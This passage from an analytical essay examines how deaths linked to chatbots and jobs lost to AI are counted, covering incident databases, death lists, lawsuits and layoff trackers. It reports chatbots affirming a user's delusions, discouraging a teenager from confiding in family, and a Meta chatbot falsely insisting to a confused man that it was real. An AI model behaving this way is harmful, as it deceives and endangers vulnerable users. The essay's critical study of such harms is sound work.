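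Many people cite the database's numbers. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, uses its yearly totals, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts them, with a warning that figures for past years keep changing. The 2026 World Disasters Report used the MIT tracker's version of the same records. Such citations put the count in front of officials and may well have made it easier to argue for reporting laws. To show that the count changed a law, someone would need a drafter's notes, a hearing or an amendment that relied on it.

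## Counts of deaths linked to chatbots

Counts of deaths linked to chatbots cover only a few dozen cases, far fewer than a general AI database does, so a reader could look them all up in a day. But most of the deaths on the best-known lists are suicides, which rarely have a single cause, and the company usually disputes the chatbot's role.

### Who keeps the lists

LLMDeathCount is a website that keeps a running total of deaths linked to chatbots. In the post announcing it, brianpeiris made the causal claim that chatbots "have led people to their deaths, often by suicide", but gave no criteria for including a death. The total was 23 in early March 2026, according to MEXC's *LLM deaths reach 23 after man dies* (2026), a news article that a cryptocurrency exchange reposted. The deaths dated from March 2023 to February 2026. The site attributed 16 to ChatGPT and two to Character.AI, a service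 where people talk to invented characters.

The people on the list were aged 13 to 83. Suzanne Adams was 83 when her son killed her in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT's responses had affirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. The list apparently isn't limited to people who used chatbots.

ChatGPT is linked to 16 of the deaths, or 70% of the total. Mengesha and colleagues put its share of chatbot use at around 80% at the start of 2024 and 60% at the end of 2025, so 70% is about what one would expect if all chatbots were equally dangerous.

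Wikipedia's list has something closer to an inclusion rule. Someone, no matter who, must have cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor in the death. By late 2026 the list had about 40 deaths, and nearly half of those people had been killed by someone else. One entry is for a soldier who shot himself in Las Vegas just before his truck exploded. Police said only that he had used ChatGPT to look up explosives and firearms.

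DeathBench has an openly political purpose. In *deathbench.com*, a request for donations on the charitable funding site Manifund, its founder wants to give campaigners a cumulative index they can cite, so that AI companies can't run "a PR playbook on every single instance in isolation". The founder also hopes to earn people's trust before the "first AI mass casualty event", and may lobby later. The founder promises a "conservative" method that publicists can't easily dismiss, but doesn't describe it. A campaigner has some reason to want a long list, but also a reason to leave out weak cases, since companies could easily use one bad entry to discredit the rest.

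Other groups collect people's own accounts. The Human Line Project, a support group that began in Quebec in 2025, had gathered hundreds by the end of that year, mostly about delusions, and relies on what the senders say happened. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation about harm from chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026). A count of deaths would not include her client Irwin, who was repeatedly hospitalised against his will. Jain believes he survived only because his mother kept pushing to get him care.

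### Which deaths belong on a list

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. OpenAI says he was already at risk and had broken its terms of use, a defence covered by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The company also says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These claims could all be true, since he could have been at risk before he used ChatGPT and at greater risk afterwards.

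Sophie Rottenberg's case is harder, because ChatGPT did suggest that she get more help. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Rottenberg, who was 29, described her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without the chatbot, she might have told one of them and lived, or she might have told nobody. The result of the but-for test depends on which of these would have happened, and no transcript can show that.

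Another death on Wikipedia's list passes the test more clearly than most of the suicides. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had begun to have episodes of confusion, died after falling while hurrying to catch a train to meet a Meta chatbot that posed as a woman and had repeatedly told him it was real. Without the chatbot, he would have had no reason to make the trip.

In South Korea, police charged a woman with murdering two men in motels in early 2026. They say she had asked ChatGPT whether mixing sleeping pills with alcohol could kill someone. MEXC's article describes these deaths under a heading about a woman who used "an LLM to kill two men". But the danger of that mixture is common knowledge and a search engine would have confirmed it, so the questions are much better evidence of the suspect's intent than of harm caused by ChatGPT.

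A tally could count the Tumbler Ridge shooting as one incident or as nine deaths, including the shooter's. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in the British Columbia town. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police, and she had opened another account.

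*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in September that students and staff were joining seven earlier suits by victims' families. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported 41 suits by November, including those by the provincial government and the school district.

| What someone counts | Total |
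| --- | --- |
| Events | 1 |
| People the shooter killed | 8 |
| Deaths, including her own | 9 |
| Lawsuits in September 2026 | 37 |
| Lawsuits in November 2026 | 41 |

The lawsuits also make two different claims about how the technology contributed to the deaths. The first is that OpenAI should have warned the police, which would be a failure by the company's staff even if ChatGPT had refused every request. According to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for doing so. The second is that the chatbot's replies helped her prepare. A reader could accept the first claim and reject the second, but a list of deaths does not distinguish between them.

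LLMDeathCount seems to have left the shooting out at first. MEXC's article describes a student's death in December 2025 as the third most recent on the list, so at most two of the 23 people died in 2026, most likely the men in South Korea. The volunteers may just have been slow to add the shooting, since the news about Van Rootselaar's account was only a couple of weeks old. Adding her eight victims would have raised the total from 23 to 31.

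### From 77 entries to three cases

To test their method for reading incident databases, Mengesha and colleagues considered conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations each year an AI system encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, then checked the matches by hand.

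| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 |

Matches rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other, while individual cases only tripled, from a base of one or two. Of the six matches in the AI Incident Database in 2025 that were not individual cases, three were safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give bad replies, and three were *composite narratives*, stories about a general problem rather than one person.

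The composites distorted a second measure even more. The team's software also estimated how many harms each entry described. Its total for the AI Incident Database rose from two harms in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, an apparent increase of at least five-thousandfold. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

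Two entries help explain why the OECD's total grew so fast. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) includes an opinion piece about teenagers who use chatbots as a lifeline. The software labelled that piece an incident because it mentioned reports of deaths. OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) covers a Senate hearing at which parents described deaths already reported in the news. The software classed this as an incident too. A set of deaths is therefore likely to produce more entries as politicians pay more attention to it.

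### Estimating the harmful conversations

Since so few cases reach a database, the team also tried to estimate the number of harmful conversations directly. The starting point was a disclosure by OpenAI in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. The calculation has four steps:

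1. Estimate the number of Americans using chatbots each week. ChatGPT's worldwide users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% were American. Scaling up for other chatbots, using their share of web traffic, gives 34 million Americans at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. Assume that 0.15% of them discuss suicide with a chatbot in any week, throughout both years.
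3. Multiply by the share of replies that go wrong. From OpenAI's published tests, the team took this to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones.
4. Add up the months.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
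| Harm per exposure | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The bottom row restates one of the inputs. The team calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying all conversations by the share of bad replies, so dividing harmful conversations by all conversations gives that share back. The 0.6 for 2024 is the 60% from the third step. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how many people were using chatbots at the time. If the 0.15% were wrong by a factor of ten in both years, the bottom row wouldn't change.

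The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. Ordinary conversations about suicide probably go better, and if so, the figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. But bad replies in the challenging conversations may matter most. OpenAI also published nothing on models before GPT-4o, the default for much of this period. Models also tend to do worse in long conversations.

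Annual totals also don't show the rise and fall within 2025. Monthly estimates from the same inputs go from roughly 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 to a peak of about 650,000 in July 2025, then down to about 125,000 that December. The annual total rose by two thirds, but the monthly figure ended no higher than it began, even though there were seven times as many users by then. The team acknowledges that its method can't detect a spike and reversal within a year.

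Mengesha and colleagues gave their conclusion "medium" confidence. They allowed for the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Their model gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, a 32% probability that the trends were too unclear to classify, and a 10% probability that use and harm per use were both rising.

The most doubtful assumption behind those numbers is that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. Google had published no comparable figures by May 2026. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with people instead of challenging them. We can infer little from ChatGPT's improvement about a 14-year-old talking to one of those characters. The team suggests a separate analysis of teenagers, which would be more useful than the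 national average because most of the best-known cases involve teenagers.

### How many suicides to expect anyway

Altman's estimate of 1,500 suicides a week among ChatGPT users covered the whole world. The same calculation for the United States uses better-known numbers. If 18% of ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users were American in December 2025, that makes 153 million people. About 14 Americans in every 100,000 die by suicide each year:

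153 million × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 21,400 a year, or about 59 a day

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, the number of its American users who would die by suicide in an ordinary day would exceed the number of deaths worldwide that LLMDeathCount had attributed to it in three years.

The calculation can't show that the chatbot is harmless, though. If it raised users' risk by 1%, there would be about 210 extra deaths a year, many times the number on any list, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, there would be about 210 fewer. National statistics wouldn't reveal either effect, because the country's total of around 49,000 suicides often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

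The rate of 14 per 100,000 is also an average over everyone, including children too young to use a chatbot and old people who have never tried one. Lonely or depressed people may use chatbots more than others. Users who tell a chatbot that they are planning to die are at far greater risk than the average person. The proper comparison for them is with equally suicidal people who don't use chatbots, but nobody has the rate for that group.

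Defenders of the lists reply that many of the cases involve more than mere use of a chatbot. There is a transcript in which the chatbot seems to encourage the person, and coincidence can't explain what it wrote. This is a good reply, but a bad conversation can also come before a death without causing it. Suppose that one in ten of the 21,400 had told ChatGPT about their plans, and that it replied badly 8% of the time, the lowest rate in the calculation above. About 170 deaths a year would then have a transcript containing a bad reply, even if no reply had changed what anyone did.

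The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example should concern both sides. If it is roughly right, the lists include only a small fraction of the deaths that would qualify, because a death is listed only if the family finds the conversation and decides to make it public. Rottenberg's parents found her conversation five months after she died.

### The lives nobody counts

Critics also point out that no website lists the people a chatbot has talked out of suicide. There are probably some. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Those 30 people chose to use the app and were judging its effect on themselves, so their reports are about as strong as evidence as the accounts that the Human Line Project collects, and it would be inconsistent to accept only one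 of the two.

Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis should subtract the harm that chatbots avert. They estimate that about 8 million of the conversations in 2025 went well and 4 million went badly. If one in 10,000 good conversations saved a life and one in 10,000 bad ones caused a death, chatbots would have saved 800 people and killed 400. If bad conversations were three times as likely to cause a death as good ones were to prevent one, the number killed would rise to 1,200. Nobody knows either fraction, so the number of deaths on a list can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

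For many purposes, a count of deaths doesn't have to show the net effect of chatbots. Regulators don't excuse a car with a faulty brake because cars get people to hospital. If a company can prevent harmful replies without losing helpful ones, a few well-documented failures are enough reason to do it. The fall from 60% to 8% in OpenAI's own tests suggests that this is at least partly possible. The net effect matters much more for a proposal to ban teenagers from chatbots, because a ban would end the helpful conversations as well as the harmful ones.

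### Transcripts and sealed evidence

A transcript gives a list of chatbot deaths one big advantage over the parents' lists of deaths linked to social media, because it records what the person saw, in order, and what they wrote back. But DeathBench's founder says most cases lack full transcripts because only the family, the company and their lawyers hold them. The founder hopes to hire someone to approach families personally.

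The public usually sees only selected evidence. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father found the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that the flourishing mind suffers among people. The shared language suggests that the conversations shaped how he described his unhappiness. It is weaker evidence that they caused it, because he might well have raised these ideas himself if he was already brooding on them, and the word count can't show whether he or ChatGPT raised them first.

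Companies' own documents supply some of the missing information. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI had found before Adam Raine's death that some users seemed to form emotional connections with the more human-like version of its chatbot, and had written that this might reduce "their need for human interaction". After his parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. These admissions make the families' account more plausible because they describe a way months of conversation could go wrong, but they don't establish that this happened to a particular person.

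Only OpenAI could compare suicide rates before and after August 2025 among people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT. When it changed its default model that month, the share of bad replies in its tests dropped sharply. If such replies cause many deaths, suicides in this group should have become less common soon afterwards. The study would compare populations instead of listing more cases, but it would require linking accounts to death records, which raises serious privacy problems, and the effect might still be too small to detect.

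The dispute over sealed evidence has gone furthest in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, where OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's conversations secret. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered them released on 8 December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly for advice about explosives and other weapons. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it.

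Much of the material was already public. *Mother Jones* had reported, relying on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on improving it. Full logs should show whether those passages are typical and what she asked for but didn't get, which could help either side.

### Lawsuits are not findings

Lawsuits now supply many of the new cases, but the number of suits is a poor measure of the number of deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), Jain's organisation, announced three suits against OpenAI on one day in October, and only one concerned a death. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people and led to 41 suits, most of them from students and staff at the school. Tech Justice Law also keeps a tracker that is useful for following cases through the courts.

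By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records by the maker of a wellbeing app. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed, writing that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The company settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026 without a trial, and has since gone into bankruptcy proceedings.

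As in the social media suits, a settlement means that no court rules on what caused the death. American families have no equivalent of Molly Russell's inquest unless a case goes to trial.

OpenAI is trying to have the Tumbler Ridge cases dismissed before then. According to McIntyre, its two main arguments are that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games, and that it had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a psychotherapist's for some users, and he relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI answers that neither it nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge accepts that answer, the cases could end without a decision on whether a warning would have saved the eight people.

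New kinds of plaintiff and defendant keep appearing. Several states sued OpenAI in October 2026. In November, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit alleging that Google's Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. A list that accepts allegations will grow with each suit, whether or not the plaintiffs win.

### What changed after the deaths

Politicians and companies acted quickly once families began to sue, and most of the main steps came within ten weeks of the Raines' lawsuit:

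- 26 August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI.
- 2 September: OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT.
- 11 September: the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, orders OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and others to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children.
- 16 September: Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testifies at a Senate hearing on chatbots.
- 29 September: OpenAI launches the parental controls.
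- 13 October: California's governor signs Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots.
- 28 October: Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.
- 29 October: Character.AI says it will stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

There is no sign that anybody in this sequence relied on a running total. The senators heard from parents, each of whom described one child. The deaths publicly known by then would have made a very short list, which is much easier to dismiss beside hundreds of millions of users than a father reading from his son's messages. The similarity of the families' stories probably mattered too, as it did with the first reports about RotaShield, but people can notice that two or three accounts resemble each other without a tracker.

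Some of these efforts began before the Raines' lawsuit. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, about three months after Garcia sued and before Adam died. Garcia supported the bill. The Raines sued as the legislature neared its final votes, which may have helped the bill pass. Character.AI had announced its first set of protections for teenagers in October 2024, as Garcia's case became public. The GUARD Act has moved more slowly. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate.

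In response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the company revised its rules on when to contact the police about a user. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not reported the account. Reporting more users could prevent another attack. But a system that scans hundreds of millions of people for rare threats will also send the police to many who were never going to hurt anyone, and a count of deaths would not include those visits.

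California's law may eventually produce an official count, though of crisis referrals rather than deaths. Since January 2026 it has required companies to tell people they are talking to a machine where they might otherwise be misled, and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That will be the first regular public figure on the subject to come from a legal duty instead of the news. The figure will also rise if the software gets better at recognising someone who needs help.

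## Counts of jobs lost to AI

Employers who cut jobs often say that AI is the reason, so people who count lost jobs can start from a cause the employer has stated. Hardly anyone counting chatbot deaths can do this. OpenAI, for example, disputes most claims that ChatGPT led to a death. But employers are explaining cuts they ordered themselves, and some explanations make them look better than others.

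### What the trackers count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work, publishes a monthly total of the job cuts that US employers announce. It sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave, and has included AI as a reason since 2023. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers cited AI for 20,992 of the 75,321 cuts they announced in November 2026. That brought the number of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year, about a fifth of all cuts announced that year, and to 214,218 since 2023.

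Challenger's figures for announced job cuts can include vacancies that a company closes and hiring that it no longer plans, as well as layoffs, as the exchange operator CME Group explains. Some of the layoffs are also years away. In November Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut between 20% and 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Procter & Gamble's four-year plan therefore probably makes up much of November's total for cuts attributed to AI. The October total was only 1,265.

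The headings matter too. In mid-2025 Challenger had attributed only 75 of the year's cuts to AI, but about 20,000 to "technological updates", which included automation and AI, according to IT Brew's *Worries about AI coming for your job might not be overhyped* (2025). By December the AI total was 54,836. Employers may well have replaced more people with AI in the second half of the year, but some of the jump could come from a change in what they called it. (The running total has had an ordinary arithmetic problem as well. The figure of 91,753 that longform.social (2026) quotes for February 2026 fits the later totals only if someone added January's 7,624 cuts twice.)

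JobLoss.ai belongs to the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. It covers mass layoffs since 1 January 2025 and relies on reports from large news outlets. Its total passed 90,000 in the spring of 2026 and 125,000 by June. Michalewski (2026), in *Four tools that measure AI's impact on the job market*, describes the three labels it uses:

- *explicit*, when the company itself cited AI or automation in an official statement;
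- *blamed*, when credible media named AI as the main driver;
- *mixed*, when AI was one of several reasons for a restructuring.

So a journalist can supply the cause, which Challenger's method doesn't allow, and AI can be a minor reason. Layoffs.fyi, which the entrepreneur Roger Lee has run since 2020 to track layoffs at technology companies, has a separate AI list with an even wider rule. *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes any layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, including cuts that free up money for AI spending and cuts at companies whose customers have switched to AI. A job cut to help pay for a data centre is lost because of AI in one sense, even though no software is doing the work.

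Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, made a similar point in April, saying that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him and also reports a count by Goldman Sachs economists, who found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Challenger's total at that point was about 193,000.

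### Amazon's 14,000 job cuts

On 28 October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 office jobs. In a memo, it told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company had to become leaner. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason for the cuts was culture, by which he meant too many layers of management, and that they weren't really about money or, for the moment, AI. But in June he had written that AI would shrink Amazon's office workforce over the next few years.

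| Count | What happens to the 14,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Challenger, all job cuts | Included |
| Challenger, AI job cuts | Depends on which reason Challenger recorded |
| JobLoss.ai | Probably included in full, as "mixed" or "blamed" |
| Layoffs.fyi's AI list | Probably included in full, if the press blamed AI |
| New York's layoff notices | Only staff in New York, and no notice blames AI |
| California's unemployment tracker | Only those who claim benefits there, sorted by occupation |

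The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) confirms that Challenger's total for October 2025 includes Amazon's cuts, but does not report which reason they were listed under. Employers cited AI for 31,039 cuts that month, so Amazon could account for almost half of those or none.

Amazon would probably have cut some of those jobs anyway. It had hired heavily during the pandemic and had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, when AI could do much less office work. It was also spending enormous sums on data centres. The number of jobs lost to AI might be 2,000 or 10,000, and perhaps even Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, couldn't say which. A tracker that counts either all the cuts in an announcement or none of them will therefore be wrong.

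### Why employers might exaggerate or stay quiet

Blaming layoffs on AI makes a company sound more modern and less troubled than blaming falling sales. Groupon's shares rose by about 10% after it cut 400 jobs and cited AI, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Shares in Block, a payments company, also jumped when it cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools, but Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees in 2019 to more than 10,000, so it may simply have hired too many people. Challenger counted 4,680 job cuts attributed to AI that month. If that count includes Block, about 85% of the national total rests on Dorsey's explanation.

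Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly six in ten companies admitted to presenting layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven when the real reason was financial. The finding may be less damning than it sounds, because it is surprising that so many companies would admit this, and managers who emphasize AI's role aren't necessarily inventing it. The same page also lists AI layoffs, including up to 55,000 at the British telecoms company BT by 2030. When BT announced that plan in 2023, it expected AI to replace only about 10,000 of those workers.

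Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. Disclosing it may anger customers and remaining staff and draw attention from politicians. *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions this reputational risk and the difficulty of tracing a layoff to a technology when companies can take decades to reorganise around it. Intuit's chief executive first cited AI for 3,000 job cuts and later backed away from that explanation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) concludes that nobody should take employers' figures at face value, since employers have incentives both to overstate and to understate AI's role. Nobody has measured which incentive is stronger, so we can't correct the totals by scaling them up or down.

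Laid-off workers rarely blame AI. In a Gallup survey from early 2026, reported by Forkast, only 1% of them named AI or automation as the main cause. This looks impossible to square with Challenger's figure of about 20%, and workers may not know the real reason. But most of the gap comes from the denominators. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and the great majority of them never appear in a public announcement:

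142,393 ÷ (11 × 1.7 million) ≈ 0.8%

Even if every job cut that employers attributed to AI had happened, and AI had caused all of them, AI would account for less than 1% of layoffs in 2026.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Layoff trackers can miss jobs that disappear without anyone being laid off. An imaginary insurer has 1,000 people answering customers' questions, and 15% of them leave each year. It buys a chatbot and stops replacing them, so after two years about 720 remain. It also ends a contract with a call centre abroad, whose 300 agents worked for another company. The work of nearly 600 people has gone, but the insurer hasn't laid anyone off, so JobLoss.ai and Layoffs.fyi would have nothing to record. Challenger could count the unfilled posts only if the insurer announced them. Lichtenberg makes the same criticism of Goldman's figure of 208,000, which leaves out hiring freezes,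 vacancies that managers never post and teams that shrink as people leave.

The totals also leave out jobs that AI creates. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, beyond the normal trend in construction. Subtracting the job losses from this figure to get a net gain of 111,000 would be misleading, because the construction figure is an estimate, much of the work ends when the building opens, and a laid-off graphic designer in New York can't easily become an electrician in Louisiana. Some companies also move people instead of replacing them. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in 2026 and moved about 7,000 other employees to work on AI agents.

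Goldman has also modelled the net effect in the industries that AI affects most, and as of June it estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. Challenger's AI total is surprisingly close, averaging about 13,000 a month for 2026. But Goldman's figure is an estimate of jobs destroyed minus jobs created, including posts that nobody filled, while Challenger's adds up the job cuts that companies attribute to AI in press releases. The two figures would probably diverge if companies changed how they talk about AI.

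### California's unemployment claims

Researchers can avoid asking employers why they cut jobs by starting with everyone who lost one. The California Policy Lab, a research group at the University of California, does this with the state's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) published the first results in June in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* and update them monthly. They look up how exposed each new claimant's occupation is to AI, then check whether claims from highly exposed occupations have risen compared with 2019 and early 2020. They count every claimant from those occupations, whatever the reason for the layoff.

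One study of unemployment claims in California found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and May 2026. Those occupations' share of all claims didn't rise by a statistically significant amount either. But claims rose and stayed high among college graduates in exposed occupations, while claims from workers with little exposure didn't change noticeably. Exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area also filed many more claims, as did those in technology and professional services.

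The statewide result doesn't contradict the announcements, because the AI job cuts they imply are too few to stand out in the claims data. Employers announced 137,050 job cuts in California in the first eleven months of 2026. If they blamed AI for a fifth of them, as employers did nationally, that makes about 2,600 a month. Workers in highly exposed occupations were filing about 50,000 new claims a month. Even if every person affected filed a claim, the announced AI cuts would add roughly 5% to that. This is close to the 4.4% by which the three-month average moved in September's update, a change that can be explained without AI.

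That update also gives a second, higher figure of 65,300 claims a month. The team uses two measures of exposure, one based on AI's potential to affect an occupation and the other on what researchers have observed, and different occupations count as highly exposed under each. A campaigner could easily quote either number as a count of AI layoffs, although most of the claimants would have lost their jobs even if chatbots didn't exist. The California Policy Lab's *CAIT Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that neither the tracker nor any existing dataset can determine whether AI caused a particular layoff.

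Unemployment claims miss laid-off people who find work quickly, don't qualify or never apply. More importantly, they miss people who have not yet had a job to lose. If AI mainly hurts graduates looking for their first position, the harm won't show up in either unemployment claims or Challenger's totals.

### Young workers and payroll records

Payroll and hiring records can pick up those missing graduates. Three studies from 2026 used such data and reached different conclusions:

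| Study | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Stanford University, August | US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France, October | Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount hadn't discernibly fallen |
| Statistics Canada, November | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

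The Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, use records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their 19% figure is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, rather than a fall in exposed jobs alone. For example, the gap would be 19% if young people's employment fell from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 111 in other jobs. An earlier version of the study put the gap at 13%, and Founder Reports reported this as a 13% decline.

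The American and French results can be reconciled. If a company stops hiring graduates, its group of 22- to 25-year-olds shrinks even if it sacks nobody, because the 25-year-olds turn 26. Employment in that age group can fall quickly while total headcount barely changes and unemployment claims stay flat. This would explain how AI could be reducing entry-level hiring without causing widespread layoffs.

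Canada's result suggests that a weak economy could be responsible for much of the drop, if youth hiring has also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects. The Stanford team partly deals with this by comparing workers within the same company, so that a bad year for the company affects both groups. That doesn't help if companies in general want fewer junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. Many companies hired too many of them when interest rates were near zero, and rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. California's findings are ambiguous in the same way, because technology companies in the Bay Area both adopted AI early and hired heavily during the pandemic.

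The country also matters. French employers, for example, find it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so they would probably cut hiring first. There is now fairly good evidence of some effect on young people in jobs exposed to AI, but the size of that effect is still very uncertain.

### How politicians used the numbers

In December 2025 the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2025), a North Carolina Democrat, published a report on AI and jobs that relied on Challenger's total at the time, 54,694. Foushee said tens of thousands of Americans were receiving AI-related layoff notices that holiday season. Her claim is just about defensible if October's announcements are counted along with November's 6,280 cuts. But the report described all 54,694 as "jobs lost", although the total counts cuts that employers had announced.

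Other politicians and campaigners preferred forecasts, which give much larger numbers. The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), written for Senator Bernie Sanders, warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that number by asking ChatGPT which tasks in federal job descriptions a machine could do. Steinhauser (2026), who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wrote in an op-ed that AI could destroy 300 million jobs worldwide. The number matches a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate, but that was an estimate of how much work AI could expose to automation, not how many jobs it would destroy.

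Campaigners also use Challenger's numbers to produce new estimates. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) introduces a tool that combines AI-attributed cuts with average salaries to estimate lost wages per person in each state, and shows the result on a shareable card. Any exaggeration by employers of AI's role in the cuts would inflate the estimate, and the real loss also depends on how soon people find other work.

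Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Companies would also have to report posts they left unfilled and people they hired because of AI, which would cover much of what announcements miss. The senators announced the bill a day before Challenger published its October figure of 31,039, so the jump in that figure can't have prompted it.

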